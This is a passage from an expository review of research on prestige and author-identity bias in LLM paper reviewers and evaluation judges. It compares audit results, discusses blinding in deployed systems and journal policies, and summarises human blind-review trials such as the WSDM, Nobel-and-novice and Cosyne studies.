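| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | – |

Rounding could produce Ministral's jump from 4.3% with hard ratings to 68.6% with soft ratings, which *Justice in Judgment* presents as a hidden bias that alignment training may be masking. Soft ratings have two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win, while hard ratings tie unless the difference is enough to change the whole number.

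Excluding ties, Ministral favored the stronger institution in 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones. On accepted papers, five of the seven models with both kinds of rating showed a weaker preference by this measure in their soft ratings than in their hard ones. Soft ratings are useful because they reveal the direction of a bias with far fewer papers. They don't show that the bias is stronger than it appears in the hard ratings, and a win rate doesn't measure how many points the scores differ by.

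An author's publication record affected ratings more than their university did. In over 40% of comparisons on accepted papers, QwQ-32B, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Small rated a paper higher when the author had 100 publications at top venues instead of none. They rarely favored the author with none. Most models also rated a senior researcher's paper above an undergraduate's more often than the reverse. Some of the smaller models favored the senior researcher in 6% to 15% of comparisons, and several other models did so in over 25%. The direction of gender effects varied by model.

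It makes some sense for a publication record to count for more than an employer, since it is more informative about the individual. But a hundred publications against none is an extreme contrast that few real pairs of authors would show.

### Reading the changed decisions

The study then measured how often an affiliation would change a paper's outcome. It set a cut-off for each model using the ratings that model gave without author information, added an affiliation, and counted the papers that crossed the cut-off.

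| Model | Rejected → accepted (%): strong / weak | Accepted → rejected (%): strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 21.4 / 17.5 | 3.2 / 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 16.7 / 10.3 | 10.3 / 17.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 7.1 / 4.8 | 19.0 / 23.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 6.3 / 3.2 | 17.5 / 23.8 |

Prestige accounts for about 4 percentage points of the first figure. Adding a famous university turned about a fifth of rejections into acceptances, and adding an obscure one did the same for 17.5%. The percentages match 27 and 22 papers out of 126, a difference of five papers. The rest of the first figure comes from adding an affiliation of any kind, or from noise.

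The study can't separate those two explanations. Each model always produced its most probable output, which removes one source of randomness, but even an irrelevant change to a prompt can alter a long review and its final rating. A control that replaced the affiliation with an uninformative line would have shown how many papers cross the cut-off because of such a change alone.

Comparing strong with weak affiliations avoids the problem. With a strong affiliation, the share of papers that move up is 2 to 6 points higher than with a weak one, and the share that move down is 4 to 7 points lower. All eight comparisons in the table favor the stronger institutions, so the effect is probably real, but it's several times smaller than the most striking figures.

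The table also shows that including any affiliation affected the models very differently. QwQ-32B judged papers more leniently, while the two DeepSeek models judged them more harshly, even those from strong institutions. A conference that added affiliations to its prompt would have to set a new cut-off.

### Famous economists

A famous person's name can have a much larger effect. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) had four models rate 1,220 economics papers from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), as reviewers for one of the top five journals. The bias test used 27 versions of each of 330 papers: one blinded, six with different universities, and 20 with different authors (ten leading economists and ten random names).

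The table gives the change in rating compared with the blinded version.

| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
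| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Putting a prominent man's name on a paper raised GPT-4o mini's score by more than 0.30, the difference between its scores for papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals in the sample and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. That is a large effect, since the study uses journal rank to measure the quality of papers.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that random names made no significant difference, but their estimates show small but significant increases for GPT-4o mini, and a decrease for Claude when the random name was a woman's. They also call the gap between leading men and leading women a penalty for women. It may be, but it could also reflect differences in fame among the ten real people named. Random women did no worse than random men with three of the four models, which makes a general penalty less likely.

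GPT-4o mini favored prestigious institutions in all three audits so far. Its reaction to individual economists may be stronger because their names reflect a whole career, much like the 100 publications in *Justice in Judgment*.

In the quality test, all four models gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals without seeing the authors or the journal, even after the researchers controlled for length and field. Journal rank is an imperfect measure of quality, since top journals also publish weak papers and may favor famous authors. Still, the blinded models could clearly tell something about a paper's quality from its text alone.

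### CVs and famous names on abstracts

A judge that sees only an abstract should have more reason to consider who the author is than one that sees the full paper. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They attached an invented CV to each of 500 abstracts, using an impressive CV in one experiment and an unimpressive one in a second. In another experiment, they put a famous researcher's name on each of 1,000 abstracts.

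Unimpressive CVs had the most widespread effect, lowering the marks given by three of the four models. Famous names came next, and impressive CVs had the weakest effect, with no significant effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mixtral-8x7B.

The analysis has a weakness, though. Many abstracts already had top marks and could not rise, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Abstracts chosen for extreme marks tend to get more ordinary ones the next time, whatever changed in the prompt. Low marks would therefore rise after an impressive CV, and high marks would fall after an unimpressive one, even if the models ignored the CVs' content. Running each prompt twice gave identical marks, but that doesn't rule out this effect, because adding a page of text is a much bigger change than repeating a prompt.

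This is probably only part of the explanation, since the effect of a CV differed so much between models. Including a neutral CV would have settled the question, as would directly comparing the marks under the two CVs, which the study collected for the same 500 abstracts.

Sajeva and Merialdo also found that the smallest model, Llama3-8B, was the least biased, and suggest that larger models may contain more information about authors and institutions. They compared one small model with three larger ones, so the link between size and bias is still a hypothesis.

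### An audit that found nothing

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of author identity. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 with no author listed, an author at a highly ranked institution, or an author at an invented institution with a modest-sounding name. Average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively from Qwen, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from Pixtral.

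This is only limited reassurance, because the scores barely responded to quality either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models, working from the text alone, scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. A judge that gives every paper the same score will pass a test for prestige bias. If someone ranked papers by these scores, even a shift of 0.05 would be a quarter of the gap between the best and worst groups.

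The more informative part of the audit tested whether the models could catch known errors. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up in the abstract that contradicted the results section, and checked that each one could be found. The two models caught 12% of them with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Their chance of catching an error was about the same whether or not they saw an author, and whether the institution was famous or invented, so there was no sign that a famous name made them read less carefully. Missed errors were a bigger problem than author bias, since even the better prompt left nearly four in five undetected.

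### How a small shift decides a borderline paper

Many of these effects are a small fraction of a point. A calculation shows when effects this small matter. Suppose papers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's score for the same paper varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that a prestigious name adds 0.1 to a paper's score, and the conference accepts every paper above a fixed cut-off.

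| Paper's usual score | Chance of acceptance without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 50% | 63% |
| 0.3 below | 16% | 25% |
| 0.6 below | 2% | 5% |
| 1.0 below | under 1% | under 1% |

If the conference accepts 30% of papers, the name raises the average paper's chance of acceptance by only about 3 percentage points. Most papers are too good or too bad for the name to change the decision, so almost all of the effect falls on the few near the acceptance threshold. Ten published *PNAS* articles are therefore a poor sample for detecting changed decisions.

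Whole-number ratings further concentrate the effect in a few papers. If a model gives one paper in 20 an extra point and leaves the other scores unchanged, the average shift is 0.05, but the extra point may well decide whether that paper is accepted.

The same method allows a rough comparison of the effects found in the audits. *Prestige over merit* reports a prestige penalty of about 0.08 standard deviations in the editor's score. At a venue that accepts 30% of papers, an advantage of that size would raise a paper's chance of acceptance to about 33%. When GPT-4o mini is the judge, a leading male economist has an advantage of about 0.67 standard deviations, which would raise the chance to about 56%. Whether an operator should worry about names therefore depends heavily on which names the judge will see.

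### What deployed systems see

The best-known deployments withhold author names, so the effects above are mostly warnings about what could happen under other designs.

At AAAI-26, the AI reviewer received only the submitted anonymous PDF, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). It could also search the web, but the prompt for that stage included an instruction to disregard preprints, which are the public copies most likely to show authors' names. This reduces the risk that the reviewer learns who wrote a paper, but only if the model follows the instruction.

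Some authors identified themselves anyway. After the system had written all the reviews, a second model screened them for possible problems, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Biswas and colleagues report that this process turned up several papers that broke anonymity, for example through acknowledgments or links to public websites. The AI reviewer had already read those papers by then, so checking the PDFs before review would have been more useful for blinding.

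The AI in the ICLR 2025 trial didn't judge papers. It read human reviews and suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) gave it the paper's text and the written parts of the review, but withheld the reviewer's scores, which could have anchored its feedback. They neither accessed nor stored identifying information about authors or reviewers. Reviewers later updated 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and it played no part in acceptance decisions.

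NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed an experiment in which reviewers work with a language model under different conditions. It promises to log random strings instead of identities. This protects people in the stored data but doesn't control what the model can read during a review.

### Rules for reviewers

Many reviewers use chatbots on their own initiative, so the rules for human reviewers matter too. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 had help from a language model.

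Some venues forbid or restrict reviewers' use of AI. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, bars reviewers from using generative AI tools in any way in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, and separately tells them not to look for authors' identities. AAAI tells its human reviewers not to put submissions into systems that might share them, and lets them use AI tools to improve a review's wording but not to write its content. The robotics journals of IEEE RAS (2026) have used double-anonymous review since April 2025 and prohibit analyzing manuscripts on public AI platforms.

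Other policies allow some use of AI. *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, permits AI assistance if reviewers disclose it and still assess the paper themselves. According to the Alignment journal's summary of publishers' policies, Nature Portfolio requires disclosure and bans uploads to external services, while Taylor & Francis allows AI only to improve a review's language.

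AAAI and IEEE RAS justify their restrictions by confidentiality, but protecting confidentiality does little to reduce bias. A reviewer could keep a paper confidential by running a model on a private computer, and the model would still process whatever is on the title page. If the venue hides authors' names from human reviewers, the names are usually hidden from their tools too. At single-blind journals, which include most economics journals according to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the names are in the file. That is the setting where a leading economist's name had such a large effect, and where an informal user is least likely to think of removing it.

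### What observation can show

Watching a blinded system in operation reveals leaks, such as a review that mentions the authors. It can't show how the system would treat names, because nobody has varied them. The AAAI-26 reviews contained no scores, so an outsider would have to grade them for harshness before comparing them. If papers from obscure universities then got harsher reviews, the papers might be weaker, the AI might be reacting to their style, or it might have inferred who wrote them.

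*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an observational study of human decisions, compares machine learning papers with equal review scores and finds that those by prestigious authors did better at the final decision. Almost all of the gap occurred among papers whose preprints had already made the authors identifiable, which suggests that knowing the authors' identities caused it. The study doesn't settle whether the decisions were unfair, since the people making them may have used identity as evidence of quality.

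The study therefore adds an outcome test. If less prestigious authors had faced a higher bar, their accepted papers should have done better afterwards than comparable papers by prestigious authors. The less prestigious authors' papers did better in 56% of 27 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. This gives no evidence of a higher bar, but it can't rule one out. The test is also less reliable if fame itself improves the later outcome, as it may with citations.

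An operator can test an AI reviewer much more simply, by running the same paper with and without its authors' names. The AAAI-26 system cost less than $1 per paper, so reviewing 1,000 real submissions twice would cost under $2,000, though the operator would also have to get permission and compare the results. Real submissions would include the borderline cases missing from *Prestige over merit*, and real names would preserve any connection between authors and quality, which random labels destroy. The test would also update the evidence, since AAAI-26 used GPT-5 and the audits above all tested older models.

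## Tests of what a judge loses when information is withheld

The swap tests above measure the harm from trusting bad labels. The experimenters made the labels false or assigned them at random, so a judge that ignored every label would have lost nothing. The tests therefore can't measure the harm from hiding an informative label.

In Zhao and colleagues' code experiment, the "expert handbook" label was on the right answer only half the time. If a platform's label were on the right answer 80% of the time, the smaller judge's reaction to it would raise accuracy on new programs by about 10 points. The label would have to be on the right answer more than 54% of the time to raise accuracy at all.

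To measure what a judge loses when blinded, researchers need true metadata and ground truth. Invented facts, such as those Schuster and colleagues used to study source preferences, can't provide either. But the most thorough tests of withheld information concern task context, which blinding is supposed to leave in place.

### Judging without the source documents

On seven public benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues compared judges that saw the material an answer had to respect with judges that didn't. (They call the second group "blind", but those judges lacked task context, not metadata, so "uninformed" is clearer here.)

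In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The clearest figures come from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so a better model did not make up for the missing documents.

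The gain was much smaller for dialogues, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639, and for summaries of long documents, where it rose from 0.689 to 0.700. On two sets of translations from English, the judge found fewer errors when it was shown the original text.

### Feedback from an uninformed judge

Missing context can do more damage when a system acts on the judge's reports. Kumar and colleagues had a judge list the faults in an answer, had the model that wrote the answer revise it, and scored the revision automatically. The instruction-following test contained 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as rules about length or format. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct.

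| | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Feedback from an uninformed judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Feedback from an informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |

On instruction following, the uninformed judge's reports were clearly worse than no report. With its feedback, the models fixed about as many requirements as when told only to revise (90 against 98), but they broke 331 instead of 56. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell in every round.

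This judge saw only the response, without the user's request. Most real systems withhold less, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a judge that saw the request but not the rules on format and length, as might happen when an operator keeps those rules in a separate prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

The other two columns, question answering and arithmetic, are weaker evidence. Being told to revise lowered the models' question-answering scores nearly as much as the uninformed judge's reports did, and it lowered their arithmetic scores far more. Feedback from the informed judge in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also left arithmetic scores slightly lower than before. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the informed judge, its feedback improved all three scores.

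### Context that misleads or goes unused

Showing a judge correct material can also make it less accurate. Many evaluation teams already have a reference answer for each task, so they might show the judge that answer instead of the source documents. Kumar and colleagues tested this substitution on news summaries and on questions with one right answer, again using balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
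|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference answer | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%, probably because two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so a true sentence looks unsupported if the reference omits it. On questions with one right answer, where this problem doesn't arise, the reference helped more than the source.

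The wrong source can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source passages with passages from an unrelated item, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it saw the right passages and 12.4 when it saw none.

Other kinds of irrelevant context seem harmless. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges classify user requests as safe or unsafe. Some requests contained slang or mentioned events after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of requests it flags that are unsafe.) Explanations written for other requests did no noticeable harm. A judge can easily ignore the definition of a word that isn't in the request,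 but an unrelated article gives it something to check the answer against, and nearly every sentence will fail that check.

The explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit on requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. So the value of context depends on what the judge would otherwise have to guess.

Judges may also disregard context that conflicts with their training. Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy in the prompt, for example by declaring every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. They changed over twice as many when the prompt asked them to sort the requests into "1" and "2" under the same rules, without mentioning safety.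 This suggests they understood the rules but kept to the idea of safety learned in training. An operator who writes unusual criteria should therefore check that the judge applies them.

Blinding must leave task context in place, which can be hard when the same document also contains metadata. In the hospital paper's packet, the data notes name the hospitals. A script that deleted every file mentioning an institution would also delete the only account of how the hospitals recorded admissions. Replacing the names with "Hospital A" and "Hospital B" would keep that account.

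An operator can often shorten the context, though. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge saw only the source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It caught 98% as many errors as a judge with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms.

### A true label beside a random one

The cleanest comparison of true and random metadata comes from a forecasting task. In *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models ten survey answers from an anonymous person and asked them to predict that person's answers to seven other questions. One version of the prompt left out the country where the survey took place, and another gave the true country. Two more gave a country drawn at random from six. One of these explicitly left open how the country had been chosen, and the other described the choice as random and unrelated to the person.

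Lyu and colleagues scored the forecasts by Brier loss, the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the person's answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50/50 forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Giving the true country reduced the loss by 0.040 on average (95% interval 0.024 to 0.056).

The benefit is real but modest, and it comes from questions chosen because country helped predict the answers in earlier data. One of the seven questions accounted for about half of the gain. Without it, the average reduction was 0.022.

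Naming a random country also pulled the forecasts towards that country's typical answers. On a scale where 1 is the full difference between the named country's answers and the six-country average, the pull was 0.214 whether or not the prompt disclosed that the country was random. The interval for the difference between the two prompts runs from about −0.016 to 0.017, so the disclosure had little or no effect on average. Only one wording was tested, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will discount a field because the prompt describes it as worthless.

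Whether the field is worth showing therefore depends on how often it is right. The random country with no stated origin raised the loss by about 0.014 on average, although the interval includes zero. If the models reacted the same way to a bad entry in a real database, showing the field would start to reduce the average loss once about a quarter of its entries were genuine and the rest random. But for Qwen3.7-Max, the true country lowered the loss by only 0.027 and the random one raised it by 0.052, so about two thirds of the entries would have to be genuine. These are rough estimates, but they show that two models can need different policies for the same field.

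### Publishers' records in fact-checking

Fact-checking is closer to judging, and true information about sources has helped a little there. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 611 claims with known answers for which a web search had found both supporting and opposing pages. Three older open models judged each claim from a few retrieved paragraphs, with or without notes on the publishers' reliability from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check.

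When the models answered directly, the notes raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 71.4% to 73.2%, Mistral's from 77.6% to 79.9% and Qwen 2's from 78.4% to 79.2%. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%, because "no" was the right answer for 486 of the claims. Only Mistral with the notes beat that score, by 0.4 points. Macro-F1, which gives both answers equal weight, rose by about 2 points for Llama and Mistral. When Llama reasoned step by step before answering, the notes made almost no difference.

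Using the notes too early could also do harm. When Ge and colleagues converted them into credibility scores and used those scores to help select the paragraphs the model saw, Llama's accuracy fell to about 68%. They point out that a highly credible outlet may not have published anything that bears directly on the claim. Credibility is therefore a poor reason to withhold evidence from a judge, though it may help the judge weigh evidence it has read.

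The publisher's name probably would not have worked as well as the notes. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news source had given a different figure. How far the models changed their answers barely correlated with the source's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07).

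The experimenters made up the figures and paired them with sources regardless of accuracy, so the models lost nothing by ignoring the sources in this test. When asked to rate a source before updating, though, the models gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with an established reliability index, so they had some information about reliability. Even after they gave these ratings, the correlation between the index and the size of their updates rose only to about 0.09. An operator who wants a judge to use reliability should probably supply a rating and check its effect, rather than rely on the judge to infer reliability from a name.

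A speaker's record is narrower than a publisher's reputation. *AuthorityBench* (2026) notes that LIAR, a well-known fact-checking dataset, uses each speaker's history of true and false statements as a main signal. Any test of such a history must exclude the statement being judged, or the history will contain part of the answer.

### Authors' records, retractions and citations

The best evidence for showing reputational metadata comes from predicting retractions. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 biomedical papers, about a quarter of them retracted. They described the standing of each paper's authors, institutions and journal in words such as "low" or "very high", based on citation records and journal rankings. Adding these descriptions raised the model's average F1 on new papers from 66.5 to 76.2 out of 100. All the other models tested also improved,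 by at least 1.3 points.

This gain is much larger than the one from the notes on publishers. The model saw only titles and abstracts, so it had little other information to use. In the prestige model above, names are also most valuable when the judge can barely inspect the work.

Part of the gain could be circular, however. If the reputation data were recorded after the retractions, they could include warning signs that no editor could have seen when the paper arrived, such as a journal losing its ranking because of a scandal. A fair test would use only records that existed on the day of submission.

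Chen and colleagues also compared predictions for papers with similar abstracts but different reputations. They found signs of bias against low-ranked journals for 46% of the test papers, against low-ranked institutions for 13%, and against authors with few citations for 8%. This comparison can't show how much of the difference was justified, since low-ranked journals may have more retractions. Having two models argue for and against each paper before a third decided removed 30% of the suspected bias but lowered F1 to 73.5. Giving the model related papers to compare removed 81% but lowered F1 to 49.9.

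The comparison added author, institution and journal reputation all at once, so the share of the gain due to author reputation is unknown. A journal editor already knows which journal is considering the paper, so only the gain from author and institution reputation would matter to the editor. Chen and colleagues advise against using their system to reject manuscripts automatically or to rank researchers.

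Author data seem less important for predicting citations. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts a new paper's citations from its text, field, date and a network of its authors, institutions, venue and references. Retraining it without the network raised its error by 6.6% on papers from the same period as the training data and by 4.2% on later ones. Removing a separate adjustment for field and date raised the error by about 10%.

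The network contains much more than the authors. When Cao and colleagues altered one item of metadata at a time for 20 computer science papers, changing the venue moved the predictions most, and changing the authors had a much smaller effect. The test was small, and it shows what the system relies on rather than how much each item improves its accuracy. Still, a paper's field and date appear to be at least as useful as the whole network, and an operator can show both without identifying anyone.

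The text alone also predicts citations fairly well. *MIRAI* (2026) describes earlier work that used only titles and abstracts to predict whether papers would fall above or below a citation cut-off, and was right 80% of the time. However, citations measure attention, so these results don't show that author data would help a judge decide whether a paper is sound.

### Five hard cases

A judge loses little when a field is hidden if it can check the same thing in the text, or if a narrower field provides the same evidence. The experiments above cover only some of the cases that worry people most, so much of what follows relies on argument rather than measurement.

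The loss is easiest to see with retractions. A judge usually can't detect one from the text, because the journal publishes the notice later and separately. An operator can't rely on the model's memory either. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly claimed that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted.

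To account for a retraction, a judge needs only the retraction notice, with its date and reason, and not the author's name or any general measure of reputation. If the judge is evaluating a literature review, it needs the notices for the studies the review cites. The reason matters because a journal may retract a paper for an honest error in one analysis, or for an ethical problem that doesn't affect the numbers.

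Conflicts of interest are harder because the text can reveal only some of their effects. Suppose a drug's maker pays for a trial that compares the drug with too low a dose of a rival. A judge that knows the usual dose can spot the problem without knowing who paid. But it can't see a second trial that the company never published, or an outcome that the researchers measured but didn't report.

The judge would find some omissions by checking the trial's registered plan, which counts as task context because the trial was supposed to follow it. To help with omissions the plan doesn't reveal, the judge could read a short statement that the funder sells the product and controlled the analysis. The company's name would add little except its general reputation, which could sway the verdict either way.

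The value of a publication date depends on the question. The date doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. For medical advice, a judge that has the current guideline can check whether the advice is right today, so the date adds little. Without the guideline, the date is useful evidence that the advice may be obsolete.

The judge needs the date to decide whether the advice was reasonable when someone wrote it. But then it must apply an old standard instead of the one it learned, and the safety judges' reluctance to follow a changed policy suggests that a date alone may not be enough. Supplying the guideline from that year would give the judge a definite standard to apply. The year is usually precise enough, and a full date could make the author easier to identify.

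A medical adviser's qualifications matter most when the advice depends on something the judge can't see. A judge with official prescribing information can check a recommended dose without knowing who recommended it, but a judge without a photograph can't check the claim that a rash looks harmless. In that case, it helps to know whether the writer examined the patient and holds a license in the relevant field.

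"Professor at Harvard Medical School" is a poor substitute for those two facts because it adds prestige without establishing either. An operator also has to verify the license. Leaving out an unchecked claim seems safer than labeling it "unverified", because in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, disclosing that a label was random did not reliably reduce its influence.

The strongest case for looking at an author's past is a record of fabricating data, since a careful fabricator can produce numbers that look normal. It also shows how much more informative specific metadata can be than broad metadata. Suppose that 1% of submitted papers contain invented data, and that authors whom an investigation has found guilty of fabrication wrote 20% of those papers but only 0.2% of the honest ones. Learning that an author has such a record raises the probability of invented data from 1% to about 50%. Now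 suppose that famous institutions produce 40% of the papers with invented data and half of the honest ones. Learning that a paper comes from a famous institution lowers the probability only to 0.8%, and learning that it doesn't raises it only to 1.2%.

These numbers are made up, but they also illustrate a danger of the narrow field. Half of the papers by authors with a record would still be honest, so marking all of them down would often be wrong. It would be better to ask for the raw data or, for the hospital paper, confirmation of the admissions from the hospitals. An editor could compare the author list with a register of misconduct findings and request this evidence separately, without showing the name to the judge that scores the analysis.

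## Trials of blinding among human evaluators

Most of the experiments on AI judges above measured only the verdict. Journals, funders and employers have hidden names from human evaluators in real selections, and in a few cases researchers tracked what later happened to the papers or employees. These trials can't show how a language model reacts to a name, but they show how blinding changes a selection process, including some unintended effects.

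### Author names at journals and conferences

In an early trial from 1987 to 1989, the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind review or to double-blind review, which hides the author's name from referees. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that blinded referees were more critical and that the journal accepted fewer of the papers they read. Authors at top-ranked and low-ranked universities did about equally well under either system, but authors at mid-ranked institutions or outside universities did better when referees knew who they were. The pattern was similar for men and women.

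This doesn't fit the idea that referees simply reward prestige, since the top universities should then have lost the most from blinding. However, referees may have recognized the most famous authors anyway. The journal's editor, Orley Ashenfelter, also called the findings on bias ambiguous. But according to Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, he believed the trial had persuaded the board to adopt double-blind review by showing that the method of refereeing affects which papers are accepted. In 2011, the American Economic Association announced that it would end double-blind review because anonymity had become hard to maintain and referees had less information, for example about conflicts of interest.

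Each paper in Blank's trial went through only one kind of review, so she had to compare different papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared verdicts on the same 500 papers under both kinds of review. They randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining in half and showed author names to only one half. Nine in ten papers received two reviews from each half.

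Among papers that blinded reviewers scored equally, the odds that a reviewer who saw names would recommend acceptance were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A 30% chance of a recommendation to accept would rise to 41%, 40% and 47% respectively. The effect of having a female author was not statistically significant.

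These figures may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues used a paper's average blind score to control for its quality, but the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so only about 55% of the variation in the average of two scores comes from the papers. The rest comes from the reviewers. If famous authors' papers really were better, Tomkins and colleagues would have attributed nearly half of that advantage to the authors' names. But even the reviewers who saw names read PDFs that omitted them, which may have weakened the effect.

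The reviewers also had some choice over what they read. Those who saw names asked to review 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for the blind reviewers, and were more likely to choose papers from top universities and companies. After all the scores were in, the blind reviewers learned the names and could revise their scores. They changed 41, while those who had seen names from the start changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

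### A laureate's name and a novice's

A single very famous name can matter much more. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by two of its own authors, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The version they received named only Smith, only Inoua or neither.

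The table covers the 313 reviewers who saw no name before they agreed to review the paper. It gives the percentage who made each recommendation.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Smith | 22.5 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |

Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17. Smith's name also improved the ratings on all six questions about the paper, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can check a table by looking at it, so the better ratings look more like a halo effect, in which a good general impression spreads to every detail, than careful use of a track record.

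Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation itself. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were more lenient than those who had accepted an anonymous one. This offset enough of the penalty that his results no longer differed significantly from those under anonymous review.

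The experiment used only one paper, which nearly half of the anonymous group would have rejected, so a name could change many reviewers' verdicts. Weaker labels can have much less effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found that neither had much effect. In the audits of AI reviewers, too, leading economists' names changed ratings more than their universities did.

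### Whether blind selection was worse

Blinding could change which submissions are accepted and still make selection worse. Uchida tested blinding at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference, by randomly assigning 245 reviewers to see author names or not. Each of the 657 submissions went to two reviewers who saw names and two who didn't. Reviewers who saw names scored papers by senior authors nearly 0.25 standard deviations above papers by students. Blinding reduced that gap by over 60% and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. Using only the blind scores would have nearly eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and senior authors.

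Five years later, Uchida looked up each paper's citations and whether a journal had published it. Blind scores predicted both about as well as non-blind scores. The papers each method would have accepted were also similar, and Uchida could rule out an average difference between the two groups of more than 5 citations, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

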